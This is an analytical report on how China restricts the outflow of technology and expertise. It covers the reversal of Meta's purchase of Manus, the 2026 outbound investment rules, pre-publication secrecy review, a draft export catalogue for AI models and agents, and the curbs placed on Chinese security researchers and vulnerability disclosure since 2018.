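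It is also hard to connect the bans to Meta's decision, because Meta owned the company and the founders could not cancel the sale themselves in exchange for permission to travel. The bans could have influenced Meta indirectly. It had bought a business whose chief executive and chief scientist could not come to the office, and it may have worried about what would happen to them if it refused to cancel the sale. The founders also had a strong personal reason to organise a buyback.

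Meta had other reasons to comply. Gordon describes how Beijing has built up legal tools for pressuring foreign companies and has used antitrust rules against deals involving Intel and Nvidia. The order also came a few weeks before President Trump's planned visit to Beijing. Perhaps most important, Meta had buyers, which made the company much easier to give up. A person close to the deal told Lianhe Zaobao that the former shareholders' new money let Meta recover the $2 billion it had paid.

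Nobody has shown that the exit bans caused the reversal. They probably made it easier, but the NDRC's order and the offer of a full refund might have been enough without them. The case is therefore weak evidence that barring two founders from leaving China would persuade a foreign owner to reverse a purchase if it stood to lose its money.

### What Beijing kept

The reversal came late for a measure meant to protect technology. Meta had owned Manus for about five months when it put up the data barrier in June. Quartz, citing Reuters, reported that former Manus employees kept working in Meta's Singapore office while their founders were stuck in China. Deleting user data and separating computer systems would not remove what Meta's engineers had learned from their new colleagues. How much they learned, and whether any of it was worth protecting, isn't public. Gordon suspects that Manus was not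 especially strategic and that Beijing was reacting to an obvious attempt at "Singapore-washing", in which a Chinese company moves to Singapore to shed its Chinese identity.

Beijing did not bring all of the talent back to China either. In December 2026 Manus still had its Singapore office, with more than a hundred employees, and was still active in Japan and San Francisco, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026).

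The company's ownership changed. In October Manus announced that it had raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion, in a round led by the Chinese private equity firm Boyu Capital and the investment firm IDG. A source close to the deal told Lianhe Zaobao that regulators had achieved their aim of stopping the sale and that Chinese capital now dominated the shareholding. This fits Yuyuan Tantian's message that a Chinese AI company may expand abroad as long as it doesn't sell itself entirely to foreigners.

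A state can intervene in a sale much more easily when the assets are still in the country. China later blocked the Japanese group SoftBank's $5.4 billion purchase of the robotics business of the Swiss company ABB because the purchase included operations in China. The companies were considering leaving those operations out of the deal. Meta had already promised to close Manus's Chinese operations, but that did not satisfy the NDRC. The founders' knowledge and the technology they had developed in Beijing were harder to leave out of a sale.

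### The outbound investment regulation

The State Council has since given ministries a more direct way to review such a sale. Its regulation on outbound investment came into force on 1 July 2026, too late to apply to the original Manus deal. Xinhua's English version of the full text is mistitled *Regulations of the State Council on Foreign Investment*, although the regulation covers investment going out of China.

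The regulation covers companies, other organisations and resident individuals in China who acquire ownership or control of a business or asset abroad, whether with money or by contributing assets or equity. A founder in Beijing who puts a Chinese company's assets into a new parent company in Singapore would therefore seem to be making an outbound investment.

Article 15 provides for a security review of outbound investments that may affect national security, and of the later "transfer or disposal" of related assets and rights. On a natural reading, officials could review the founder's move to Singapore and then, separately, the sale of the Singapore company to an American buyer. They would no longer have to treat a sale between two foreign companies as foreign investment in China. Everyone involved has to cooperate and obey the decision.

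Article 13 deals with knowledge. Investors may not export technology that China prohibits from export, and they need permission for technology that it restricts. The article then names four ways of moving technology through people:

- sending technical staff across the border
- organising people to work in another country
- giving technical guidance across the border
- arranging training across the border

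The article bans these activities only when they would transfer prohibited technology, or restricted technology without permission. A Chinese company can send an engineer to its Singapore office to repair servers, or train foreign staff to sell its products. This distinction will be hard to apply in practice, because an engineer sent abroad for routine work knows the same things as one sent to pass on a training method.

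The article also applies only to investors carrying out outbound investment, so it does not cover an engineer who resigns and takes a job at a foreign company, although the general export control rules still apply. According to *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations*, published by the Chinese politics newsletter Tracking People's Daily, Beijing will probably use Article 13 for another purpose as well. If a Western company that relies on skilled Chinese staff wanted to move some of its production elsewhere, officials could stop it from sending those staff to help.

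The two translations give different fines for an investor who makes a prohibited investment and ignores an order to stop it. The fine is between 0.5 and 1 per cent of the investment in Xinhua's version, and between 5 and 10 per cent in the newsletter's. On an investment of $100 million, the maximum would be either $1 million or $10 million. Officials can also confiscate illegal gains and order the investor to dispose of the shares. The managers responsible face fines of up to 100,000 yuan, or roughly $14,000.

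That personal fine would matter little to a founder expecting hundreds of millions of dollars from a sale, who would care far more about losing the proceeds or the freedom to travel. The regulation contains no exit ban and leaves people's exit and entry to other rules, such as Order No. 841.

### What founders might do now

Gordon says founders who stay in China lose access to American funding and chips, while those who move abroad later risk trouble from Beijing if they try to sell or list the company. He thinks some may set up abroad from the beginning.

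The regulation is meant to keep technology in China, but it may encourage some founders to leave before they have built any, because it applies to investors within China. A founder who already lives in Singapore and starts a company there, with foreign money and newly written code, would have made no outbound investment from China. But if a company writes its first version in Beijing and moves once it succeeds, as Manus did, officials have something to review.

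Gordon predicts that founders will leave earlier because of Manus but gives no example of one who has. TikTok and Shein moved before the case, for other reasons. Lianhe Zaobao notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral have set up in Singapore, but their arrival isn't evidence of what Chinese founders are doing.

The order to reverse the sale also gives investors reason to change their plans. In *Xi Is Right to Close the Pandora's Box Manus Opened*, Ren (2026) describes shock waves among venture capitalists. An analyst at the research firm Omdia told the Associated Press that the order could deter American technology companies from similar acquisitions. If it does, start-ups with Chinese roots, wherever they are based, will find it harder to promise foreign investors a profitable sale.

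Some founders may decide that it is better to stay close to China. Manus has moved closer to China since the reversal. In October it advertised 17 jobs, all in Beijing, and it is developing a product for the Chinese market. Its new valuation is twice what Meta paid, although that includes the money it had just raised. Manus had little choice, so its case doesn't show what other founders will do, but those who see Chinese investors paying such prices have less reason to emigrate.

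Starting a company abroad would not remove the risk of an exit ban like those imposed on Xiao and Ji. A founder with Chinese citizenship can build a company entirely in Singapore and still be barred from leaving China after a visit home. To avoid this, the founder would have to refuse any summons to Beijing and perhaps stop visiting family in China.

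## State review of papers, data and AI models in China

A researcher who never leaves China can still send a method abroad by publishing it. Chinese institutions therefore check papers for state secrets before publication, and other rules cover the data used in the papers. In October 2026 the government also proposed controlling the export of the most advanced AI models and the technology used to build them.

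### Clearing a paper

For most academics, the review consists of getting a form signed. Procedures differ between universities, but typically the author declares that the paper contains no state secrets, then the supervisor or project leader signs, followed by the head of the department. The university's confidentiality office also takes part if the work has defence funding or touches on a sensitive subject. The author may send the paper to a journal only after the review is complete.

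The reviewer is usually a senior colleague, who may understand the work well but has little reason to take risks. Reviewers can lose their careers for approving a paper that turns out to contain a secret, but face almost no consequences for holding back a harmless one.

The legal basis for state review is the Law on Guarding State Secrets, which also requires travel approval for people with access to secrets. The legislature revised the law in February 2024, and the changes took effect on 1 May. State secrets can include scientific and technological information. The head of an organisation that handles secrets, or someone the head appoints, decides what to classify, and the national or provincial secrecy administration settles doubtful cases.

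The revised law expressly requires these organisations to review information before they release it. It also covers data that become secret only when combined. A new category, "work secrets", includes matters that are not state secrets but whose disclosure would have some adverse effect. This threshold is low enough that a cautious department head could apply it to a good deal of unpublished research.

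A private AI company that does no classified work falls outside these duties, so it mostly decides for itself whether and how to review its engineers' papers. Rules from 2015 on scientific secrets also forbid officials to classify technology that is already public or whose spread they cannot effectively control. Many AI methods seem to be hard to control in this way.

Data are subject to separate checks. Since 2018, researchers who must give a foreign journal data from government-funded work have had to submit the data to their own institution first. The Data Security Law of 2021 added two categories that are also used in the 2026 export proposal. "Important data" are data whose leak or misuse could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. "Core data" are a smaller, more sensitive group related to national security and the foundations of the economy.

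Sending important data abroad requires a security assessment from the Cyberspace Administration. The applicant files with the agency's provincial office, which checks that the application is complete. The national office then decides, normally within 45 working days of accepting the case. In March 2024 the agency exempted data from academic cooperation that contain no personal information or important data. It also said that an organisation doesn't have to treat its data as important unless the authorities have told it that they are or published a list that includes them. A paper on a faster training method, tested on public benchmarks, would therefore normally need no assessment, though sharing detailed mapping data with a paper might require one.

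The best-documented Chinese example of central officials vetting papers comes from virology. Chinese AI research still gets published. DeepSeek, for example, published a paper in Nature in September 2025 on how it trained its R1 model, about six months after the company had reportedly taken its researchers' passports. But a paper that a reviewer blocked would not be public, so the DeepSeek paper is little evidence of how many others were blocked.

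### Papers on the origin of COVID-19

In April 2020 CNN and the Guardian reported on notices that Fudan University in Shanghai and the China University of Geosciences in Wuhan had posted online and then removed. Copies survived in web caches. Fudan's notice passed on instructions from the Ministry of Education's science and technology department, following a meeting in late March of a State Council task force on the epidemic. A paper on the origin of the virus had to pass three levels:

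1. the university's academic committee
2. the Ministry of Education's science and technology department
3. the State Council task force

The authors could submit the paper to a journal only after the task force replied. Papers on other aspects of COVID-19 needed only the university committee's approval.

In December 2020 the Associated Press reported on dozens of pages of leaked government documents, which showed that the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention had imposed its own approval procedure in February, before the universities posted their notices. In March the task force ordered central coordination of all publications on the virus and threatened to hold accountable anyone who published without permission and caused serious harm. According to the AP, the orders came from Xi Jinping.

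It is harder to say which papers the directive delayed. Scientists from the Chinese disease control centre began taking swabs at the Huanan market in Wuhan on 1 January 2020, but did not post their analysis until February 2022, and it appeared in Nature in April 2023. Shortly before it was published there, foreign scientists noticed genetic sequences from the market in an international database and downloaded them. The Chinese team then had the sequences taken down. The head of the World Health Organization said China could and should have shared them three years earlier. The approval system is an obvious explanation for the delay, though no published document connects the two.

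In June 2020, researchers in Wuhan had an American archive delete early coronavirus sequences that they had deposited there. The reasons are unclear. A year later, the biologist Jesse Bloom recovered some of the sequences from cloud storage. The Wuhan team had by then published the main mutations in a journal, which suggests that the aim may not have been to hide them.

The government was well placed to control this research because a few institutions held the samples, and foreign laboratories couldn't collect January's swabs from Wuhan again. It was much less successful at keeping the approval system secret. The university notices became public within days and the internal documents within the year.

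AI research is harder for the state to control. Thousands of people in China publish it, many of them at companies, and foreign teams can often rediscover a method using their own chips. A similar directive on AI papers would probably delay the spread of most methods but not prevent it. It might work better for results that depend on very large training runs, because few teams elsewhere could afford to repeat them.

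### What Announcement No. 48 would control

On 16 October 2026 MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to China's export catalogue. Of these, 23 are in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The public had until 15 November to comment.

The catalogue has existed since 2001. It lists prohibited technologies, which nobody may export, and restricted ones, which need an export licence. The July 2025 edition, as translated by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gives each entry a code ending in J (prohibited) or X (restricted) and "control points" that define exactly what it covers. A MOFCOM spokesperson said on the day of the announcement that 14 of the new entries would be prohibited and 26 restricted.

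In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the ministries added personalised content recommendation technology to their export control list. ByteDance then needed a Chinese licence to transfer TikTok's algorithm to an American buyer, which gave Beijing a veto over the most valuable part of the sale.

The new entry on large models is in the draft's annex. According to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the annex item by item, it restricts a model that meets any one of three tests:

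- training compute of at least 10^26 operations
- at least 2 trillion parameters, the numerical values that a model learns in training
- a place in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export

The Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang gives the same figures in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026). The United States also used the first figure in a January 2025 rule on exporting model weights, which the Trump administration later dropped.

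A developer can calculate compute and parameters before training starts, but a model's ranking depends on what other developers release. A model in ninth place on Monday could be in eleventh by Friday and no longer need a licence, and the draft's definition doesn't settle which evaluation counts if two evaluations rank a model differently. But the ranking test also covers a small, cheap model that turns out to be very good, which the other two tests miss.

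Two entries depend on the training data rather than the model's size. A large model trained on important data and then offered as a service would be restricted, and a model of any size trained on core data would be prohibited. A company that trained a small model on sensitive government records could therefore face a stricter rule than the maker of the country's largest chatbot.

According to Nanfengchuang, an AI agent is restricted if it meets any one of several tests. These include breaking a task into at least 20 steps with 80 per cent accuracy and completing 90 per cent of those steps; coordinating at least 60 agents at once; and choosing correctly among at least 200 outside tools. An agent that meets one of these tests is prohibited instead if it mainly serves defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. The draft also restricts AI chip designs for manufacturing processes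 of 14 nanometres or below and technology for clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, but not exports of finished chips.

Officials present the cyber entries as the draft's main safety measures. The draft would prohibit the export of AI technology that generates and mutates malicious code, and restrict AI-assisted discovery of software flaws, which companies in China must already report to the state. The MOFCOM spokesperson said that malicious-code technology could be used to attack critical infrastructure, and that controlling it would help keep AI under human control. This argument is more plausible for attack tools than for chip design or solar panels, where protecting an industrial lead seems the likelier motive. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes analysts who gave preventing the outflow of core technologies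 as a reason.

The catalogue also affects people, because the technology ground for exit bans and the outbound investment regulation's limits on sending staff abroad both depend partly on it. Adding large models and agents to the catalogue greatly widens the scope of both provisions. Nanfengchuang similarly describes the outbound investment rules as governing conduct and the catalogue as defining what counts as a core national asset.

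### Registration before the list is final

The proposal was still a draft in early November. Token Runner found no amended or final catalogue on 28 October, and on 2 November China Briefing's *China Technology Export Controls* (2026) still described the controls as proposed. The thresholds may still change. Two lawyers at Dacheng, who took part in discussions of the draft, told the state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian that officials had repeatedly adjusted some AI entries since the first version to keep up with the industry.

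One part applied at once. From 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list must first register on a MOFCOM website. The announcement names four situations:

- transferring ownership of the technology abroad
- licensing technology in China for use abroad
- a change that puts the technology's owner, or whoever controls that owner, in foreign hands
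- any other case that MOFCOM says must be registered

The exporter states who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at roughly what price. The rules also cover exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. Companies judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

The third situation appears to describe the Manus sale. If the duty had existed in December 2025 and Manus's technology had met one of the thresholds for agents, MOFCOM would have learned of the sale before it closed rather than after.

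Registration is not a licence. The announcement gives officials no express power to refuse it and states no penalty for failing to register. But the exit rules could provide one, because a ministry might argue that an unregistered export is the kind of breach that can help justify a technology exit ban.

The four situations don't include travel or conversation. An engineer who explains a training method to a friend in Singapore transfers no ownership and signs no licence, so the temporary duty doesn't seem to apply unless MOFCOM uses the fourth item. The permanent catalogue will cover more, because China's regulations on technology trade treat technical services and cooperation as possible exports.

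At least two companies have complied. MiniMax, a Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong, told the stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of some of its models, according to Token Runner. A day earlier, Yuyuan Tantian had reported that both MiniMax and DeepSeek had registered and then completed their releases. The four situations in the announcement don't mention open-source releases, so these companies, or the officials advising them, evidently treat an open licence as a licence for use abroad.

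### What remains open

The draft treats a model very differently depending on how it is offered abroad. The MOFCOM spokesperson said the test is whether restricted technology actually leaves China.

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Relies on technology already public through a paper or open-source release | Outside the controls |
| Offers a restricted model through an app, a website, online software or an application programming interface (API), which lets other programs query it | Outside the controls |
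| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Releases a new restricted model as open source | Automatic licence |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence or similar |
| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

A company must still apply for an automatic licence, but the spokesperson said that the export could go ahead almost as soon as the company had filed. Automatic licences also cover joint research using foreign resources, work on international standards, and data centres that Chinese companies build and run for themselves abroad.

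These exceptions fit how knowledge leaks. A foreign customer who uses a model online gets answers but not the model file, and the developer can cut off access at any time. A customer with the file on its own servers can copy, modify and keep it. Outsiders with online access can still collect a model's answers and train another model on them, and the draft does not restrict this.

As the spokesperson worded it, the exception for online access covers restricted models but not prohibited ones, so a company that trained a model on core data shouldn't assume it may offer the model to foreigners through a website. Prohibited technology presumably can't qualify for an automatic licence to go open source either, since it can't be exported under any licence.

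MOFCOM says the revision isn't aimed at any country, but also promises extra help with technology exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that Beijing has promoted. Even if the rules don't target any country, they allow officials to favour some over others.

### A published method, an open model and a cheap idea

DeepSeek published a training method called group relative policy optimisation in February 2024. It has a model write several answers to the same question, scores them, and adjusts the model towards the above-average ones. This avoids training a second model to judge the first. DeepSeek later used it to train R1, and developers around the world adopted the method.

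The draft wouldn't restrict the method, because the controls exclude technology in a published paper. An engineer could teach it in Canada without a licence. But the exclusion covers only what the paper contains. If the engineer also explained which unpublished settings made the method work in a restricted model, that explanation could count as a technology export.

Openly released versions of models are outside the controls, even if the models are above the thresholds. According to Nanfengchuang, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion, but the magazine puts it in the world's top ten. All three would be restricted if they were still private, but their developers have released open versions. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also has more than 2 trillion parameters, but it is closed, so the exclusion doesn't apply to it.

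If Moonshot finished a larger successor to Kimi K3 while the draft was pending, it would register and then publish the weights. If it finished the model after the catalogue took effect, it would apply for an automatic licence, receive it and then publish. In either case, the controls would no longer apply to the weights after publication. The ministry's only chance to stop the release would be just before publication, and under the draft it would normally allow the release. The training data and code that Moonshot kept private would stay restricted, so it would still need an ordinary licence to sell them to a foreign company.

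A team in Hangzhou could spend a month working with eight H100 chips and find a way to cut the cost of training by a third. If each chip sustained about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the month's work would use around 8 × 10^21 operations. At that rate, the team would take about a thousand years to reach the draft's compute threshold.

Suppose the team keeps the idea secret and wants to license it to a company in Singapore. According to Nanfengchuang, the entry covers the core technology of models that meet at least one of the tests. If the team's employer has already used the idea in a model with 2 trillion parameters, MOFCOM could plausibly call it part of that model's core technology. If the team has tried it only on small models, the entry doesn't seem to apply, even though the Singaporean company could then use the idea to train a very large model.

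Even a complete model can stay well below the first two thresholds. DeepSeek-V3, the model on which R1 was built, uses 37 billion parameters for each fragment of text and was trained on 14.8 trillion fragments. At roughly six operations per parameter per fragment, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the computing threshold. It has a total of 671 billion parameters, a third of the parameter limit. If DeepSeek built a model of similar size with as little computing today and kept it private, only the ranking test could apply to it.

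The draft covers large finished models much better than the ideas behind them. Its drafters may have accepted this limit. A ministry can count a model's parameters, but it would need a great many experts to judge which small experiments matter. The controls on travel and contacts cover some of those ideas, because they apply to the researcher and don't require anyone to describe the idea in a catalogue.

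### Is Beijing closing its AI?

The proposal caused alarm because Chinese open-weight models have become important outside China. Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) notes that start-ups and research institutions around the world have adopted the models as an alternative to Silicon Valley's products.

There were reasons to expect severe restrictions. Reuters had reported in July that officials were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, possibly including unreleased ones (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). According to a summary of the same reporting by the risk analysis company RANE (2026), the restrictions could have applied to open-weight as well as closed models, and officials might have made leaking a company's model technology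 an offence under the National Security Law. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* described a range of options at that stage, from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside the country.

Officials were worried about hacking. In June the US Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models because of their hacking abilities, though it later lifted the controls. RANE noted that Z.ai's GLM 5.2 was almost as good at finding software flaws as Mythos, one of those models. Anyone can download an open-weight model with such abilities and remove its safeguards. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from FDD, a Washington think tank that is generally hawkish on China, described a conflict between this danger and Beijing's strategy of spreading its models as widely as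 possible.

The October draft is much closer to the mild end of the July options. It does not restrict online access, and it gives new open-source releases an automatic licence. Companies also kept releasing models. Besides MiniMax and DeepSeek, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 within days of the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The government would probably not have let three leading developers publish in the first week if it had decided to close off China's AI.

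Thorbecke concludes that Beijing isn't shutting off the flow now but is making clear that it can. The draft's design supports her conclusion. MOFCOM could have exempted future open-source releases, as it did past ones, but chose to require an application for each. If it later wanted to keep a particular model in China, it would only have to make the licence less automatic, because the list, the filing system and the company's legal duty to apply first would already be in place.

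It is unclear when Beijing would use this power. Two months before the draft, Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warned against reading too much into Xi's call in July to "encourage open source". In the same speech, Xi demanded security and controllability, and Webster argues that the leadership wants both openness and control but hasn't decided how to balance them. The draft postpones that decision and lets officials make it one model at a time. The most likely test of how they balance the two would be a model with serious hacking skills.

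A refusal might never become public. Given how officials handle travel, a ministry could informally tell a developer that a release would be unwelcome, and the developer would have no reason to apply for a licence. The developer could say it was keeping the model closed for commercial reasons, as many companies in China and elsewhere do. Counting refused licences would therefore understate the effect of state review. A better sign would be if a developer that had always published its best model began, with little explanation, to publish only its second best.

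## China's security researchers: a precedent from 2018

Years before the reported controls on AI staff, China restricted travel, contacts and publication for security researchers, who look for software flaws that an attacker could use. The effects are easier to study than those of the AI controls because hacking contests publish their results and software companies publicly credit the people who report flaws.

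The most valuable kind of flaw is a zero-day, one that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Until the maker issues a fix (a patch), anyone who knows of the flaw may be able to use it to break in. The maker will pay to learn of it, and so will intelligence agencies, which may prefer that the maker never finds out.

### The halt to contests abroad

Pwn2Own, a contest founded in Vancouver in 2007, pays researchers to break into fully updated products and reports the flaws to the makers. *From Vegas to Chengdu* (Benincasa, 2024) traces how Chinese teams came to dominate it. They won 13 per cent of the prize money in 2014, 42 per cent in 2015, 68 per cent in 2016 and 79 per cent in 2017, when they also took the top five places. Most of the Chinese competitors worked for Tencent or the cybersecurity company Qihoo 360.

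In September 2017 Qihoo 360's chief executive, Zhou Hongyi, criticised Chinese researchers for competing abroad, although his own company had just won abroad. He said knowledge of undisclosed flaws "should remain in China". Late that year the government told Chaitin, a Beijing security firm that had also competed, to stop entering foreign contests, according to a company representative quoted in Yang's *China discourages its hackers from foreign competitions so they don’t help others*.

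No Chinese team came to the hacking contest Pwn2Own in March 2018. The organiser blamed "regulatory changes in some countries", and a spokesperson confirmed that this meant China, according to CyberScoop's *China’s government is keeping its security researchers from attending conferences*. Adam Segal, an American expert on Chinese cyber policy, said officials had told people they could not attend or report flaws to third parties, but could still report or sell them to the makers of the affected products.

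*Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) attributes the ban to the Ministry of Public Security, but no text of the ban seems to be public. The closest published text is a notice that the ministry and the Party's cybersecurity office issued in June 2018, which *New Red Tape for Chinese Cybersecurity Competitors* (Creemers and Triolo, 2018) translates in full. The notice forbids giving foreigners information about flaws that may endanger China's national security or the public interest. People who work on major state or military cybersecurity projects must register with the police when they enter a foreign contest. The notice doesn't forbid anyone to attend, so it was milder than what companies had already been told.

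In practice, officials seem to have treated some contests differently from others. Pwn2Own's organiser said the ban also covered "capture the flag" events, in which teams solve prepared puzzles or attack each other's practice systems. But Chinese teams still reached the finals of the best-known one, at the DEFCON conference in Las Vegas, every year until 2023, and Tencent's team won in 2020. Benincasa says this is because players in these events don't have to reveal zero-days.

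This also suggests that arrests were not officials' main concern. In 2017 the FBI had arrested a Chinese security expert who was attending a conference in the United States, which gave Beijing another reason to discourage travel. But the risk of arrest would have been at least as high at DEFCON, which is held in the United States, as at Pwn2Own in Vancouver, Canada, and probably higher.

### A contest at home

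In November 2018 Chengdu hosted the first Tianfu Cup, a contest modelled on Pwn2Own. Participants earned $1,024,000 for 30 flaws, and $620,000 of that went to a Qihoo 360 team, according to SecurityWeek. The June notice had said contests should not use large prizes to attract participants.

The Tianfu Cup mostly replaced the lost prize money, but some people were unhappy with it. Winners often had to share their prizes with superiors and colleagues, and large companies left many good researchers out of their teams. The contest was also not entirely closed to foreigners, as Benincasa suggests. The Singaporean firm STAR Labs announced in *Tianfu Cup 2019* (2019) that one of its researchers had broken into Adobe's PDF reader there.

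At Pwn2Own in 2022 and 2023, nobody tried to break into an iPhone or a Google Pixel, which ended a 15-year run of attempts on Apple products. Benincasa attributes this to the absence of the Chinese teams that specialised in phones. That is plausible, but commercial brokers were also offering millions of dollars for ways into phones, far more than a contest could pay. The event has survived. Its Berlin edition in May 2026 paid nearly $1.3 million for 47 zero-days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin*.

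### The 2021 rules

In September 2021, regulations from three agencies, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), added a requirement to report to the government, which the restrictions on foreign contests had lacked.

A company that does business in China must report a flaw in its products to MIIT within 48 hours of discovering it. Cary and Del Rosso list the main limits on what researchers may publish:

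- They may not publish a flaw before a patch is available, unless they coordinate with the product's owner and MIIT.
- They may not publish code that demonstrates how to exploit it.
- They may not exaggerate how serious it is.

The rules also restrict researchers' contacts. *Dragon Tails*, a conference talk by Scott and Herr, describes them as banning disclosure to anyone except the government and the maker of the affected product. A researcher in Shanghai may therefore tell Microsoft about a flaw in Windows but may not tell a friend at a security firm in Berlin.

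Under the rules, the government can learn of a flaw even if researchers never contact it. A researcher who wants to publish has to go through the maker, which then has two days to inform MIIT. Patches often take weeks or months, so the ministry can know of the flaw long before a patch exists.

It is less clear whether researchers must report flaws they find in other companies' products. Benincasa says they must. *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022), the study behind the talk, describes the duty as falling on the companies that provide the products. Cary and Del Rosso say it "seems" to extend to researchers, based on what happened to Alibaba Cloud.

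### The penalty on Alibaba Cloud

On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a researcher at Alibaba's cloud computing subsidiary, privately emailed the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j. Apache maintains Log4j, a free program that other software uses to record events. By one estimate, the flaw left a tenth of the world's digital systems vulnerable. By 9 December Chen had warned Apache that people were starting to discuss it.

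Researchers in most countries would regard this as good practice, and China allowed it. Later that month, however, MIIT suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about cyber threats, apparently because the company hadn't also reported the flaw promptly to the ministry.

Even the legal basis is uncertain. An anonymous source told Scott and colleagues that MIIT had more likely relied on a clause in the partnership contract than on the new rules. Benincasa writes that the company was also fined, but Scott and colleagues mention only the suspension. The penalty was mild for a company of Alibaba's size, and much smaller than the $2.8 billion antitrust fine it had received that April. But it came less than four months after the rules took effect and concerned the most famous software flaw in years, so security teams across China would have heard about it.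 Alibaba Cloud promised to improve its compliance.

### Did foreign companies receive fewer reports?

Many people expected the rules to discourage Chinese researchers from reporting flaws to foreign companies. Scott and colleagues tested this by counting the researchers whom software makers and open-source projects credited, and looking for changes around the dates of the Chinese regulations. They found some effect, but it was smaller and less consistent than they had expected. Their study appeared in September 2022, when the rules were only a year old.

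Benincasa used a longer series, sorting thousands of credited reports to Microsoft, Apple and Google's Android by whether they came from China, and comparing 2017–2020 with the following years. The Android shares below are calculated from his counts because his percentages for the earlier period don't match them.

| Company | Chinese reports per month, 2017–2020 | Chinese reports per month, from 2021 | Chinese share, before and after |
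|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Android) | 19 | 19 (to 2023) | 49%, then 37% |
| Microsoft | 18 | 22 (to 2023) | 27%, then 18% |
| Apple | 6 | 11 (to January 2022) | 15%, then 28% |

The Chinese share of flaws reported to Google and Microsoft fell because researchers elsewhere reported more. Chinese researchers reported about as many as before, or slightly more.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of the 2021 rules. The later period starts in January 2021, eight months before the rules took effect, and the Apple figures include only five months under them. A steady average could also hide a drop in reports after September 2021 if the number had been unusually high earlier that year.

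American sanctions had a clearer effect on some companies. In May 2020 the US Commerce Department put Qihoo 360 on a trade blacklist. The company's teams sent almost 70 per cent of the Chinese reports to Android in 2017–2020, but only 16 per cent in 2021–2023. The United States may have done more than China to stop Qihoo 360 from helping American companies fix their products. Cary and Del Rosso write that Scott and colleagues also found a significant drop in reports from blacklisted firms.

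Some of the drop came from people changing jobs. Yuki Chen, who had submitted 215 of the 314 flaws that one Qihoo 360 team reported to Microsoft, left in 2020 for a new company, Cyber Kunlun, where he submitted 197 of its 319 reports. A company's figures could therefore fall sharply when one person resigned, even though the total from China barely changed.

According to Vumetric's *China's infosec researchers obeyed Beijing and stopped reporting vulns* (2022), Scott and colleagues suggested another possibility, that researchers kept reporting but stopped giving their names. Benincasa's figures for Microsoft, however, show that anonymous reports fell from about 15 a month in 2017–2020 to 9 a month in 2021–2023. Some Chinese researchers may still have hidden their identity, but there is no sign of a mass move to anonymity.

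None of these counts measures how many researchers broke the rules. Reporting a flaw to its maker has always been legal, so a researcher who tells both Microsoft and MIIT is following the rules. Benincasa thinks most researchers probably tell both. The illegal acts would be telling a foreign colleague or selling to a foreign broker, and neither would appear in a list of credits.

As a side effect of the rules, the China National Vulnerability Database (CNVD), which helps defenders protect their networks, published fewer flaws after September 2021 and stopped publishing flaws in industrial control systems in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso think it was probably waiting for patches before publishing. If so, the rules left Chinese defenders, as well as foreigners, with less information.

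### Did the state gain use of the flaws?

There is good evidence that reports of flaws reach Chinese security agencies. MIIT must share the reports it receives with the police and China's national cyber emergency centre, which runs the CNVD. Cary and Del Rosso found that the organisations with access to the CNVD's data include an office of the Ministry of State Security and a known military contractor. Their evidence does not show how anyone uses the reports.

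The state security ministry also runs a separate database supplied by 151 cybersecurity companies. According to Cary and Del Rosso, these companies provide at least 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. They have to keep submitting flaws to remain partners, so this supply doesn't depend on the 2021 rules. Chaitin, the firm the government had told to stop competing abroad, said it would give priority to this database instead.

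The evidence that the state used flaws from the Tianfu Cup is stronger. In 2019 Google reported that a flaw shown at the first contest closely resembled one used in a hacking campaign against Uyghurs, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Benincasa writes that the campaign used it from shortly after the contest until Apple issued a patch in January 2019. In chat logs leaked in 2024, staff at i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for the government, discussed getting flaws from the 2021 contest. They wrote that "the Ministry" passed such flaws to Jiangsu province every year. The logs are weaker evidence than an official record because they show contractors discussing flaws they hoped to get, but the contractors had no obvious reason to invent the arrangement.

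It is harder to show that the 2021 rules increased Chinese hacking. Microsoft reported in 2022 that China-based groups were using more zero-days and called this a "likely" result of the rules. The security company Mandiant found that Chinese state-linked groups' use of zero-days nearly doubled between 2020 and 2022. But Mandiant's comparison starts the year before the rules existed, and the Tianfu Cup and the state security ministry's database were already supplying flaws. Hackers also find or buy flaws themselves, and investigators may have become better at detecting their attacks.

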